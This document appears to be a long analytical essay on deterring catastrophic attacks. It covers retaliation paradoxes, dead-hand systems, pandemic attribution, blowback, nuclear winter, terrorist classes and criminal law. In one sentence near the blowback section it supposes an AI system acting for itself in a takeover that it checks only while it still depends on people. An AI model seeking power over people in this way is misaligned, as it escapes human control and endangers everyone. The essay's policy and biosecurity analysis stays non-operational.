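His later article "The Toxin Puzzle" (1983) presents the same logical problem without the moral one. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money would arrive in the morning, so by the afternoon you would have no reason to drink. Since you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention at midnight. A government that wants to deter an attack is in the same position, because it benefits from intending to retaliate but not from retaliating.

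David Gauthier argued in "Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality" (1984) that carrying out the threat can be rational. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 if it were attacked and a further 10 if it retaliated. Without a threat, the chance of attack is 20%, so the expected loss is 20. With a sincere threat, the chance is 2% and the expected loss is 2% of 110, or 2.2, so making the threat is the better policy. In Gauthier's view, a rational agent judges whole policies and then acts on the best one. If it was rational to adopt a policy that calls for retaliation, it is therefore rational to retaliate, even when the agent has been unlucky and the threat has failed to prevent an attack.

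Most of the replies distinguish adopting a policy of retaliation from carrying it out. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is irrational. Similarly, it may be rational to become someone who would retaliate, but that doesn't make the retaliation rational.

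David Lewis took a similar view in "Devil's Bargains and the Real World" (1984), and doubted that real governments face Kavka's dilemma. An enemy who sees thousands of warheads has good reason to be afraid, whatever their owner privately intends. In the example above, a bluff that the enemy believed just as firmly would reduce the expected loss to 2.0, slightly better than the sincere threat. If the bluff were less convincing and the chance of attack rose to 5%, the expected loss would be 5, and the sincere threat would be much better.

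Gauthier later gave up part of his position. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he held that a rational agent sticks to a plan only while doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. Someone who carries out a threat after it has failed ends up worse off than if she had never made it. The critics seem to be right, at least about a single threat on which everything depends.

With a fully automatic system, nobody has to decide whether to retaliate after an attack. Its owners still have to decide whether to switch it on, but they do so while the threat can still deter an attack. If the system relies on duty officers, they have to decide after deterrence has failed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do if he were alone in the bunker with evidence that his country had been destroyed, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

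### Commitment and chance

The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how to make an enemy expect retaliation than in whether retaliation was rational. One way he described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) was commitment, which means giving up the ability to back down and letting the enemy see it. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight. Schelling applied this idea to the Western garrison in Berlin during the Cold War, which was far too small to defend the city but large enough that its destruction would make it very hard for an American president to do nothing.

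Perimeter's automatic parts and Kahn's machine are both commitments of this sort. Perfect commitment is dangerous because it leads to retaliation even when someone has made a mistake.

Schelling's other answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance." Zagare and Kilgour treat it as one of several proposed solutions to the credibility problem. Even if a government cannot convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war, it can take steps that create a real risk of war through confusion, panic or accident. An enemy has to take that risk seriously even if it believes the government is sane. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither would jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge.

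The risk doesn't have to be large, since the same 20% threshold applies. Chance works a little differently with the letters of last resort, because the prime minister has already decided what the orders are. The attacker doesn't know that decision, but the only thing still undetermined is what the captain will do.

### People who punish at no gain

People may want revenge more than theories of rational retaliation allow for. In an experiment reported in Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's "Altruistic Punishment in Humans" (2002), 240 students played a game for money in groups of four. Each could put money into a shared project that benefited the whole group, or keep it and still benefit from the others' contributions. Afterwards they could pay to punish one another, and each unit spent took three from the person punished. Nobody was grouped with the same person twice, so punishers could not gain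 by getting someone to contribute more in later rounds. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once in six rounds, and about a third did so more than five times. Most of the punishment fell on people who had contributed less than average.

The people who were punished knew about it, so some punishers may have hoped to make them behave better toward later partners. Molly Crockett, Yagız Özdemir and Ernst Fehr removed this motive in "The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence" (2014). They let people pay to punish someone who would never find out. Victims often did, and so did observers who had lost nothing. Retaliation after the end of a war would be much the same, because there would be no future behavior left to influence.

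Surveys suggest that many people would extend this to nuclear weapons. For "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans about an imaginary war. Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, and the invasion that followed had stalled. The president could continue the invasion, losing 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% preferred it if it would kill two million. In the two-million case, about 59% said they would approve if the president chose to use it. People who believed in retribution, such as supporters of the death penalty, were more willing to use the bomb.

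These respondents had something to gain from punishing, since the bomb was supposed to save American lives and end the war. A student's willingness to spend a few coins on punishment also doesn't show what an officer would do with millions of lives at stake. And the students were punishing the actual offender, while a missile mostly kills people who live near him. Even in a 1972 exercise, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev trembled when generals asked him to push a button, and he asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

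Given all this evidence, though, it would be risky for an attacker to count on mercy. Healey might have held back, but an attacker can't choose who will be in the submarine or the bunker. So doubt about whether people would carry out the retaliation is probably the smaller weakness of arranging it in advance.

### Whom would it strike after a pandemic?

Perimeter's sensors respond to light, radiation and pressure because a nuclear attack produces all of them at once, and almost nothing else does. During the Cold War, its designers could also assume that such an attack came from the United States or its allies. Designers of a similar system for pandemics would have neither advantage. Sensors could detect a new disease but not identify who had released it, and human investigators may need years to do so.

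An automatic system would also have to distinguish attacks from natural outbreaks. Gopal and colleagues estimate that natural pandemics killing at least a million people have occurred about every 33 years, or roughly three times a century. If a system had a 5% chance of misclassifying each one as an attack, it would have about a 14% chance of starting a war over a natural disease within a hundred years. Covid-19 would have been hard to classify, since governments still disagree about its origin.

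The designers could get around the lack of attribution by naming a target in advance, such as a rival with a biological weapons program. That rival would then have a strong reason to prevent attacks by anyone, but everyone else would have a way to destroy it. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) accepts that a commitment to retaliate could in theory deter the use of pandemic agents, but warns that false-flag attacks could easily exploit it to set nations against each other. A third country or a small group would only have to make an outbreak look like the rival's work. A more reliable commitment would be easier to exploit, because nobody would stop to ask whether the evidence was genuine.

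Some attackers would even welcome a nuclear response. If a group started a pandemic to kill as many people as possible, a nuclear war would further its aim by adding to the deaths.

The British letters are more flexible, because a person reads them. But a captain who returned after a pandemic to a country that no longer responded would have less information than one who had seen a war coming. An order to retaliate would be useless if he didn't know who was responsible. The reported alternatives, such as going to Australia or joining the Americans, would make more sense, since an ally that was still functioning might be able to identify the attacker.

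In a more modest arrangement, governments could agree beforehand that whoever survives will continue the investigation and punish the attacker, and could store samples and records where survivors would find them. Esvelt recommends a similar commitment by states to treat anyone who threatens to use pandemic agents as an enemy of all humankind, combined with better methods of tracing attacks. These arrangements would keep punishment possible for longer, but they still depend on someone surviving, so they don't refute premise 1.

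Prearranged retaliation fits a violent takeover better, because everyone would know who the attacker was. A state that tried to disarm its rivals with nuclear weapons would produce the signals that Perimeter was built to detect. But a takeover without explosions would not produce those signals, and a group that seized a country from inside would control the switch and have the right to write new letters.

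### A retaliator out of reach

Suppose that the retaliator's survival were no problem at all. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, considers a civilization in one star system that is thinking of destroying another before it becomes a threat. To escape punishment, the attacker must find all the important targets, hit them hard enough, and permanently destroy the victims' ability to strike back. There must also be no third civilization that sees the attack and decides to remove the attacker before it strikes again. If the attacker is 95% sure of each of these four things, and they are independent, the chance of punishment is

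1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185

At 90% each, it rises to 34%. With the payoffs used here, the first figure is slightly too low to deter an attacker, while 34% is more than enough.

Survivors could also rebuild their numbers over time. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would actually take about 1,400 years, and doing it in 700 would require growth of 2% a year. Either period is short for an attacker who hoped to be safe forever.

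The thought experiment shows how hard it is to be confident of several things at once, and the same is true on Earth. But Korhonen's formula assumes that the victims or witnesses know whom to punish. If they had only a 30% chance of working it out, the 34% would fall to about 10%, too low to deter an attack. On Earth, the closest equivalents to a retaliator out of reach are a submarine at sea and a settlement on a remote island. A pandemic might never reach either, but the people there might still not know who started it.

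### A pandemic agent as a deterrent

A disease that spreads everywhere would kill the attackers too, so a state could retaliate with one without knowing who they were. A state might therefore keep such a disease as its own dead hand. A weak government that feared invasion, for example, could threaten to unleash a pandemic if it fell. Esvelt thinks powerful states have little use for such agents, because they spread slowly and can't be aimed, but rogue states might want them as a deterrent.

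This would be a cheaper form of Kahn's doomsday machine, but it does worse on his list because, though frightening, it may not be persuasive. A nuclear state can test a bomb, and other countries can confirm the test with seismometers. Esvelt points out that a state could easily fake data showing that a new virus could cause a pandemic, so others might not believe the claim until someone independent had checked it. Proving it openly would mean sharing information that could let others make the virus too. If a credible blueprint were already public, a state could threaten to use it without this difficulty, but so could many other people.

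The threat is also hard to believe because releasing the agent would kill the state's own citizens, and probably its allies before its enemies if the allies lived closer. A leader about to lose everything might order the release anyway, but the subordinates who would have to carry it out might refuse. An automatic release would not depend on them, but then no one could control it.

The strongest objection to keeping a pandemic agent for retaliation is the risk of an accident. A nuclear weapon can burn or fall from an aircraft without exploding, and an accidental explosion would destroy only one place. An escaped pandemic agent would inflict the full threatened harm on everybody, though nobody had attacked. Gopal and colleagues consider accidental releases from state weapons programs a more likely source of a civilization-ending pandemic than nature. They mention a 1971 smallpox outbreak in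 Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, which may have involved a weaponized strain. Vaccinated people passed it on, and all three unvaccinated patients died. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person; if it did, the death toll could have been far higher.

Small yearly risks add up when a deterrent has to last for decades. If one state's stockpile had a 0.5% chance of escaping each year, the chance of an escape within 50 years would be about 22%. With three such states, it would be 53%. The 0.5% rate is invented, but whatever the real rate, a state could justify its stockpile only if it believed that the stockpile prevented attacks more often than it leaked, and that those attacks would have been about as bad as a global pandemic, which is worse than an invasion of one country.

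A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory by accident would also look much like an attack. If another state had committed to automatic retaliation for engineered pandemics, the accident could start a nuclear war as well as a pandemic.

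## What the attacker stands to lose

A state that released a pandemic pathogen would probably lose many of its own citizens, even if nobody ever worked out who was responsible. That prospect can restrain an attacker who is sure of never being caught because, unlike the threat of retaliation, it doesn't require a survivor who knows whom to strike and is willing to do it.

The two also come at different times. If no retaliator survives a successful attack, the attacker faces punishment only for failing. Blowback mostly follows success, because a disease that doesn't spread won't reach the attacker's own country. In the earlier model, let K be the harm that a successful attack brings back on the attacker. If success leaves no retaliator, the attacker holds back when

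(1 − p)qC + pK > pB

As p approaches 1, the punishment term disappears and the condition becomes K > B. The attacker in the last row of the earlier table had an 80% chance of success and a 30% chance of being identified after a failure, and it went ahead. Any blowback above 12.5 would have deterred it.

Blowback can deter an attacker who isn't sure it will happen. If the attacker would lose 100 from it, as much as from punishment in the model, the same 20% threshold applies.

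### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). In 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the American chemical and biological programs (U.S. State Department, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*). On November 25 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, the first time a major power had abandoned a whole category of weapons on its own.

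Nixon's public reason for renouncing biological weapons was largely that they could also harm the country that used them. Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* quotes him on their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which included pandemics and lasting genetic harm.

Biberman writes that Nixon also gave up biological weapons because he thought they were of little use on the battlefield and unreliable as a strategic deterrent. He expected that giving them up would make it easier to justify chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more, and would soften criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In the same announcement, Nixon (1969) promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol, which bans the first use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and supported the aims of a British draft treaty against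 biological warfare.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of a pandemic contributed to Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons, because two of his reasons overlap. A weapon that may infect its user's own troops is also a poor weapon. He gave up very little, since the United States could still threaten a nuclear response to a biological attack. The decision is decent evidence that blowback helps persuade a state to abandon a weapon it doesn't need. A government that was losing a war and had no other threat to make might decide differently.

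### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had the same reasons to fear a pandemic, but it signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly kept developing them. Esvelt cites its large program as proof that states may pursue such research against their own interests. The program included contagious agents, and the 1971 smallpox outbreak in Aralsk may have come from one of them. If it did, the program had killed Soviet citizens without any attack. The work continued after that outbreak and after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk.

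Neither superpower used its biological weapons against the other, though. Fear of blowback may have helped prevent their use even if it didn't stop either side from building them. Fear of nuclear retaliation would explain the restraint equally well, and no evidence from the Cold War distinguishes between these explanations.

Restraint in using biological weapons only partly reduces the risk of a civilization-ending pandemic. The stockpiled pathogens may leak, and a later leader may be more reckless than the one who ordered the stockpile.

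### Nuclear winter

Nuclear war could also severely harm the attacker. Bombs dropped on cities would start enormous fires, and some of the black smoke might rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out of the air. There it could block sunlight for years, leaving the ground cold, dark and dry, so that crops failed far from any target. A 1983 paper named this "nuclear winter" and set off a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted the rest of the decade, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024).

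The astronomer Carl Sagan, who co-wrote the paper, argued that even if the United States destroyed the Soviet bloc and suffered almost no retaliation, smoke from the burning cities could threaten American survival. *Self-assured destruction* (Robock and Toon, 2012) applies the same reasoning to the smaller arsenals of this century and concludes that an attack by either Russia or the United States could be suicidal.

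In their account, even a small war would have large effects. If India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over cities, they would use about 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's nuclear arsenals. Temperatures would still fall below those of the Little Ice Age, and harvests in parts of the United States and China would drop by about 20% for four years and 10% for a decade.

Toon, Robock and Turco estimated that a war between the superpowers with 4,400 nuclear explosions would directly cause 770 million casualties and produce 180 million metric tons of soot. In *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) calculated that if a war sent 150 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, more than 5 billion people out of 6.7 billion would starve. The United States, Russia and China would each lose over 90% of their populations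 to hunger, while Argentina, Australia and New Zealand would still grow enough food for their own people.

These figures don't quite fit an unanswered first strike. The 150-million-ton case assumes that bombs fall on American, Russian and Chinese cities, as well as on Japan and several European countries. An attacker who escaped retaliation would have no burning cities of its own, so there would be less smoke, and less still if it aimed mainly at missile silos in open country. Kurtulik quotes Robock as saying that "everyone would die from starvation" after an unanswered first strike, which goes further than Robock's published estimates. But in the same models, even 37 million tons of smoke, about a quarter as much, leads to one to two billion deaths from famine.

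### The dispute over the smoke

Most of the disagreement is about how much smoke would get that high. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split that has lasted since the 1980s. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Edward Teller, the best-known critic at Livermore, argued that too much was uncertain for anyone to know, though he didn't directly deny that the climate might cool.

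The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent review requested by Congress. The committee did no modeling of its own and gave no death toll. It found large uncertainties about the fires. Modern cities may burn differently from those of the 1940s, and a blast can put out flames or bury fuel under rubble, though the rubble may smolder and start new fires. Rain could remove some of the soot before it rose far. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than exist today. Some had assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee's scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number used in the estimate of 180 million tons.

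Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting their interests, since nuclear winter undermines the case for being able to strike first. Robock and several colleagues have campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, but possible bias on either side doesn't settle how a city would burn.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) is the newest statement of the case. It gives about 6 billion deaths from famine for a war between the United States and Russia, but this number comes from the same map as the 2023 figure, so it isn't new evidence. Other modeling groups it cites, including one that published a 2026 study of nuclear war in Eastern Europe, get similar results for similar amounts of smoke. This makes the climate part of the theory fairly solid but leaves the question of the fires unresolved. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

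The risk of famine could deter an attacker that hadn't settled the dispute. With the payoffs used here, a government that put the chance of ruinous famine at home above one in five would not attack, even if it thought the skeptics were probably right.

### Has fear of nuclear winter restrained anyone?

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who began the large nuclear reductions of the 1980s, both took the theory of nuclear winter seriously. In a 1985 interview, Reagan compared it to the volcanic "year without a summer" in the 1800s and said it was possible. Gorbachev later recalled that knowing about it "was a great stimulus to us". Robock and colleagues quote both men and argue that awareness of nuclear winter has kept nuclear states from using their weapons, though they admit they don't know how to measure the effect.

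The claim about nuclear use is weaker than the one about arms cuts. Almost nobody had heard of nuclear winter before 1983, yet nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation existed both before and after 1983, and may be enough to explain why nobody used one in either period.

Blowback also deters only attackers who take it into account. The Pentagon agency that models the effects of nuclear weapons considers blast and some fallout but leaves out fires and climate, according to a 2024 report that Robock, Xia and Mian quote. A president who relied on those estimates would see no climatic harm from striking first.

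According to the same article, nuclear strategists worry that if the United States dwelt on these effects, its enemies might conclude that it would never use its weapons, for fear of damaging the climate. The worry is reasonable, because a retaliator would suffer from its own smoke too. Survivors of a pandemic who were struggling to grow enough food would have a strong reason not to darken the sky over their fields. Even if the prospect of nuclear winter discourages a first strike, it also makes threats of nuclear retaliation harder to believe.

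### When blowback fails to deter a state

An attacker might protect its own side first, for example by storing food before a nuclear strike or vaccinating its people before releasing a disease. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes researchers' work to develop food sources that could make up for lost harvests. The researchers want to save as many people as possible, but a government planning a strike could use their work to feed only its own citizens.

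The attacker would have to protect itself from blowback very well. If it is certain of success, expects to gain 20 and faces blowback of 100, it must prevent more than four fifths of that harm for the attack to be worthwhile. Such preparations are also hard to hide. A government that vaccinated tens of millions of people just before a mysterious outbreak would give its enemies strong evidence that it was responsible. The protection might also fail, as vaccination partly did in Aralsk.

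A dictator might protect only his family, his guards and a few thousand useful specialists. If he gives other citizens' deaths a tenth of the weight an ordinary government would, he counts blowback of 100 as 10, and a gain of 20 would outweigh it. He would still have to consider what would be left for him to rule, and whether soldiers whose families he had left unprotected would keep obeying him.

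Some states may also expect to suffer the harm whatever they do, as the racing states do in Tan's model. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes a nuclear version, the "safe first strike". If neither side could protect its missiles, each would fear that the other was about to attack, and the one that struck first might expect to survive almost unharmed. Bostrom notes that Cold War planners largely ignored nuclear winter. The prospect of nuclear winter might not have done much to deter them, since a government convinced that war was coming would have expected the smoke anyway.

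A takeover brings less blowback than a pandemic or a nuclear war, because an attacker who wants to rule the world has a reason to keep it working. The main exception is a takeover that relies on AI systems its leaders can't control. An AI system acting for itself also risks blowback while it needs people to run power stations and make computer chips. This deterrent would weaken as machines took over that work.

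### Four kinds of adversary

States have reason to fear blowback because it could harm their own populations, but not everyone who might want to start a pandemic has such a reason. Esvelt divides potential attackers into four classes by what they would want a pandemic agent for. The last column of the table, which is not part of his scheme, lists what blowback would threaten for each class.

| | Estimated number | Motive for interest in pandemic agents | Can they be deterred? | What blowback threatens |
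|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful nations | Fewer than 15 | Knowledge | Yes | Citizens, economy, armed forces |
| Rogue states | Fewer than 10 | Deterrence | Yes | The regime and its subjects |
| Extremists | More than 1,000 | Coercion | Somewhat | The people they claim to fight for |
| Zealots | More than 1,000 | Mass death | No | Often nothing they want to keep |

Esvelt thinks powerful nations have a strong interest in keeping pandemic agents away from others. The danger these nations pose is mostly inadvertent, since their health and defense agencies fund research that could help someone else. Rogue states also want to keep such weapons from other actors.

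Extremists, in this scheme, want to force concessions. They have less to lose than a government and may make threats more openly, but they need their victims alive to get anything from them. A group that carried out its threat would lose its bargaining power and many of its supporters, so it has some reason to hold back even if no one could punish it.

Zealots want to use the weapon. Esvelt thinks nothing deters them except convincing evidence that every attack open to them will fail. His examples include apocalyptic cults, radicals who hope to bring down industrial society, and people who believe life contains so much suffering that it would be better if nobody else were born. For someone with the last belief, K in the model may even be negative, because blowback kills more people, which is what the attacker wants.

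Esvelt's class may be too broad, however, because it also includes terrorists who would use any means to destroy a particular enemy. Many of them belong to a nation or faith whose members would die in the same pandemic, often in larger numbers because they have worse medical care. Some might not care, but the prospect of this blowback might deter others, though only if they believed a warning that the disease would reach their own families.

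### Three ways a small group could do it

Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, ask how terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse, and describe three pathways.

The most obvious is an "existential attack", which causes the catastrophe directly or provokes others into causing it. They think an engineered disease is the only existing weapon that a small group could plausibly make and use for this purpose. An indirect attack would start a nuclear war, for instance by making an early-warning system report missiles that don't exist, or by staging a false-flag attack during a crisis. The threat of retaliation helps this kind of attacker, who relies on two states being ready to strike each other. Dead-hand systems are a particular concern.

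A second pathway is to sabotage something that protects humanity from another danger. In one example, astronomers find a large asteroid heading for Earth, and a sympathizer inside NASA wrecks the mission to deflect it. This takes much less skill than engineering a disease, but it can end civilization only if such an asteroid is on its way and nobody has time to try again.

The third is "systemic harm", in which terrorists with ordinary aims accidentally make a catastrophe more likely. A large attack might lead governments to neglect other dangers, or to remove the safeguards from a powerful AI system and use it to hunt the attackers. These attackers expect the world to go on and may have a cause, a territory or a reputation to protect, so ordinary threats of punishment might deter them. But the danger comes from the government's response, and a policy of massive retaliation could make that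 response worse.

Kallenborn and Ackerman find that such groups' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought nuclear weapons and even a machine to cause earthquakes, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. They think terrorists are extremely unlikely to end civilization in the near to medium term, because such an attack would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical group, or even one with a state sponsor.

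That judgment dates from 2023, and the paper lists AI among the things that could considerably lower the barriers. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the biosecurity experts surveyed in 2025 expected more capable systems to make large epidemics more likely. The failures of past groups, which didn't have such help, are becoming a weaker guide to what future groups could do.

### How rare are people who want this?

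Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even if they would lose a great deal themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. This is a guess, as is Esvelt's figure of more than 1,000 zealots. Kallenborn and Ackerman give no number, but argue that among eight billion people, some of them deeply depressed or delusional, at least a handful will almost certainly want to end the world.

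Nearly all of these people lack the means to carry out such an attack. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skills to assemble a virus. If one in a million people with those skills belonged to the apocalyptic residual, there would be about a 3% chance that the 30,000 included at least one member. If three million people had the skills, the chance would be 95%.

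The calculation assumes that skill and motive are unrelated, but people with the skill may be either less or more likely than others to have the motive. Years of scientific training probably filter out many people who are too disturbed or impatient to finish. But someone who already wants to kill billions may choose that training for the purpose, and a cult can recruit a scientist, as Aum did.

Bostrom considers deterrence inadequate for this group even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught. In the model, their C is close to zero. Persuasion wouldn't solve the problem either. He estimates that halving the size of the residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, since with some technologies a single attacker would be enough.

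Yet "high cost to themselves" can refer to many different losses. Someone willing to die may not be willing to lose a child or see the cause fail. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe groups that want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can follow, and many of their members expect a chosen few to survive. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* gives the example of RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s that planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries.

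A group that wants only its chosen few to survive still needs the planet to stay habitable, so doubts about its own survival might stop it. But protecting a few dozen people is far easier than protecting a country, so blowback is likely to restrain such a group less than it restrains a state. Blowback won't restrain someone who wants no survivors at all.

### Helpers, funders and suppliers

Few of these people could act alone, because harm on this scale is currently much harder for one person to cause than for a group, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out. In most cases, all the group's members would have to share its aim. Family loyalty, romance or a taste for excitement draws people into ordinary terrorism, but is unlikely to make them accept the end of the world.

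Helpers who don't share the aim are much easier to deter than the leader. If they understand the plan, they know that its success would probably kill them and everyone they love. Nobody has to threaten them, and the more likely the plan is to work, the more reason they have to refuse or go to the police. The leader therefore has to recruit only true believers or hide the purpose.

Few people believe in such an attack, and fewer still have the skills to help carry it out. Believers may also change their minds. An attack that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a group independently had a 10% chance of informing on the others before the attack. A group of five would keep its secret 59% of the time, and a group of twenty only 12% of the time.

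Concealment works better on people at a distance, such as a donor who thinks the money is for a charity or a company that sells laboratory equipment. Blowback can't restrain them, because they don't know that there is anything to fear. The threat of punishment can still restrain them to some extent. A company has an address, assets and managers who could go to prison, and most plots fail, so there will usually be a working court afterwards. If the law makes suppliers liable for selling carelessly, they have a reason to check their customers even when they suspect nothing. The penalty loses its force only if the attack succeeds completely, and a supplier deciding whether to check an order is unlikely to count on that.

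A state that shelters or finances such a group has more to lose than any company. It can expect punishment if the plot fails and blowback if it succeeds, so it should want no part in the plot once it understands what the group intends. But governments that tolerate violent groups for their own purposes may not look closely enough to discover the plot.

None of this applies to an attacker who needs no help. Each task that software or a commercial service can take over leaves one fewer person who might ask what the work is for, so the leader's own indifference to death matters more. AI may make accomplices unnecessary for such an attack, as it may for a coup.

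## Punishing preparation and failed attempts

An attack that could end civilization usually takes months or years to prepare. The police, courts and armies it would destroy are still working during that time, so they can punish the preparations even though they could not punish a successful attack. This is the main way a government can keep a threat of punishment believable.

In the earlier model, let d be the chance that the authorities catch the attacker while it is still preparing. They then know whom to punish, and no attack follows. If they miss the preparations, the attack goes ahead as before. When success would leave no retaliator, the threat deters if

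dC + (1 − d)(1 − p)qC > (1 − d)pB

A 10% chance of arrest beforehand is enough to deter the attacker in the last row of the earlier table, who would otherwise attack. Even an attacker who is certain of success is deterred once d is above about 17%.

A modest chance of early discovery can therefore deter people whom a threat of revenge would not. But the chance has to be real, and many preparations are hard to detect because they look like ordinary research. Someone who fears early punishment may also hide the work or rush it, and a government that acts on early evidence will sometimes punish the wrong party. If that party is another state, the mistake could start a war.

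### Criminal law

Criminal law can punish a plotter before any harm is done, on charges of attempt, conspiracy or possession. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, a person commits an attempt by taking a "substantial step" toward a crime they intend to commit. A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors can often charge it earlier, but it takes at least two people. Possession laws cover people who hold something dangerous without a good reason, and some of these laws don't require proof of a plan.

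American law on biological weapons uses all three. Anyone who makes or holds a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life, and so can anyone who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white supremacist ties, obtained plague bacteria by misrepresenting himself. Having them was not then a crime, so prosecutors convicted him of fraud. Congress tightened the rules on dangerous pathogens the next year. In 2001 it also outlawed holding an agent without a peaceful justification, even without proof that the holder intended to use it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to ban such weapons in private hands, though enforcement varies a good deal.

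These laws deter only if preparations are discovered. Esvelt describes Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who joined Aum Shinrikyo in 1987, started its biological weapons program in 1990 and stayed active until his arrest in 1995. By then the cult had killed people with nerve gas in two cities. Other plots ended sooner. Two recruits to RISE, the Chicago group that planned to repopulate the Earth, went to the authorities in 1972, and prosecutors charged its leaders with conspiracy to commit murder. A foreign intelligence service noticed the purchases of a man in Cologne who had made a small amount of the poison ricin, and German police arrested him in 2018. A court sentenced him to ten years.

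Members of RISE talked, and the man in Cologne bought things he had no ordinary reason to buy. A trained biologist working alone, in a laboratory where such work is normal, might give the police neither kind of clue, and prosecutors cannot charge someone who acts alone with conspiracy. Esvelt wants intelligence agencies to identify groups that would accept the collapse of civilization and to watch for contacts between them and people with the necessary skills. Watching everyone with those skills would work much less well. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of the 30,000 people Esvelt thinks could assemble a virus, investigators would have 300 innocent suspects and perhaps no guilty one.

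Arrests can also stop people whom the threat of punishment doesn't deter. If the police have a 30% chance of catching a plotter in time, a plot that would otherwise succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 56% of the time. Stopping plots this way is most of what criminal law can do against zealots, and it is closer to denial than to punishment. Penalties matter more to helpers and suppliers.

Fear of arrest can make an attack come sooner. In March 1995 Aum's leaders learned that the police were about to raid the cult, and its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway two days before the raids began. Making the gas in a rush left it impure, which probably saved lives. A group that had already finished making a pandemic agent would lose much less by attacking early.

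The law can give plotters a reason to stop. The Model Penal Code lets people escape liability for an attempt if they abandon it voluntarily, and for a conspiracy if they prevent it from succeeding. Without such a rule, a plotter who already faces life in prison has little to gain by turning back or informing on the others.

### Penalties on states for weapons programs

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop, make or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A state that prepares such weapons therefore violates the treaty long before any attack. But the treaty has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

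A member that suspects another of a violation can call for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action, including action against itself. Russia used both procedures in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia wanted.

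In the European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* (2024), Eva Siegmann notes that independent checks have debunked the Russian claims, but she still sees some value in the consultations. If states published their evidence and brought in independent experts, a real violator might face political consequences in front of nearly every government. Those consequences are mild compared with the sanctions or military action that a serious weapons program might justify.

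Secret programs can also last a long time. The Soviet biological weapons program was largely hidden until 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons. That year Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain. The evidence came in time to prevent an attack, but Western leaders only complained to Gorbachev in private. They imposed no public penalty, probably because they needed his cooperation on arms control and German unification.

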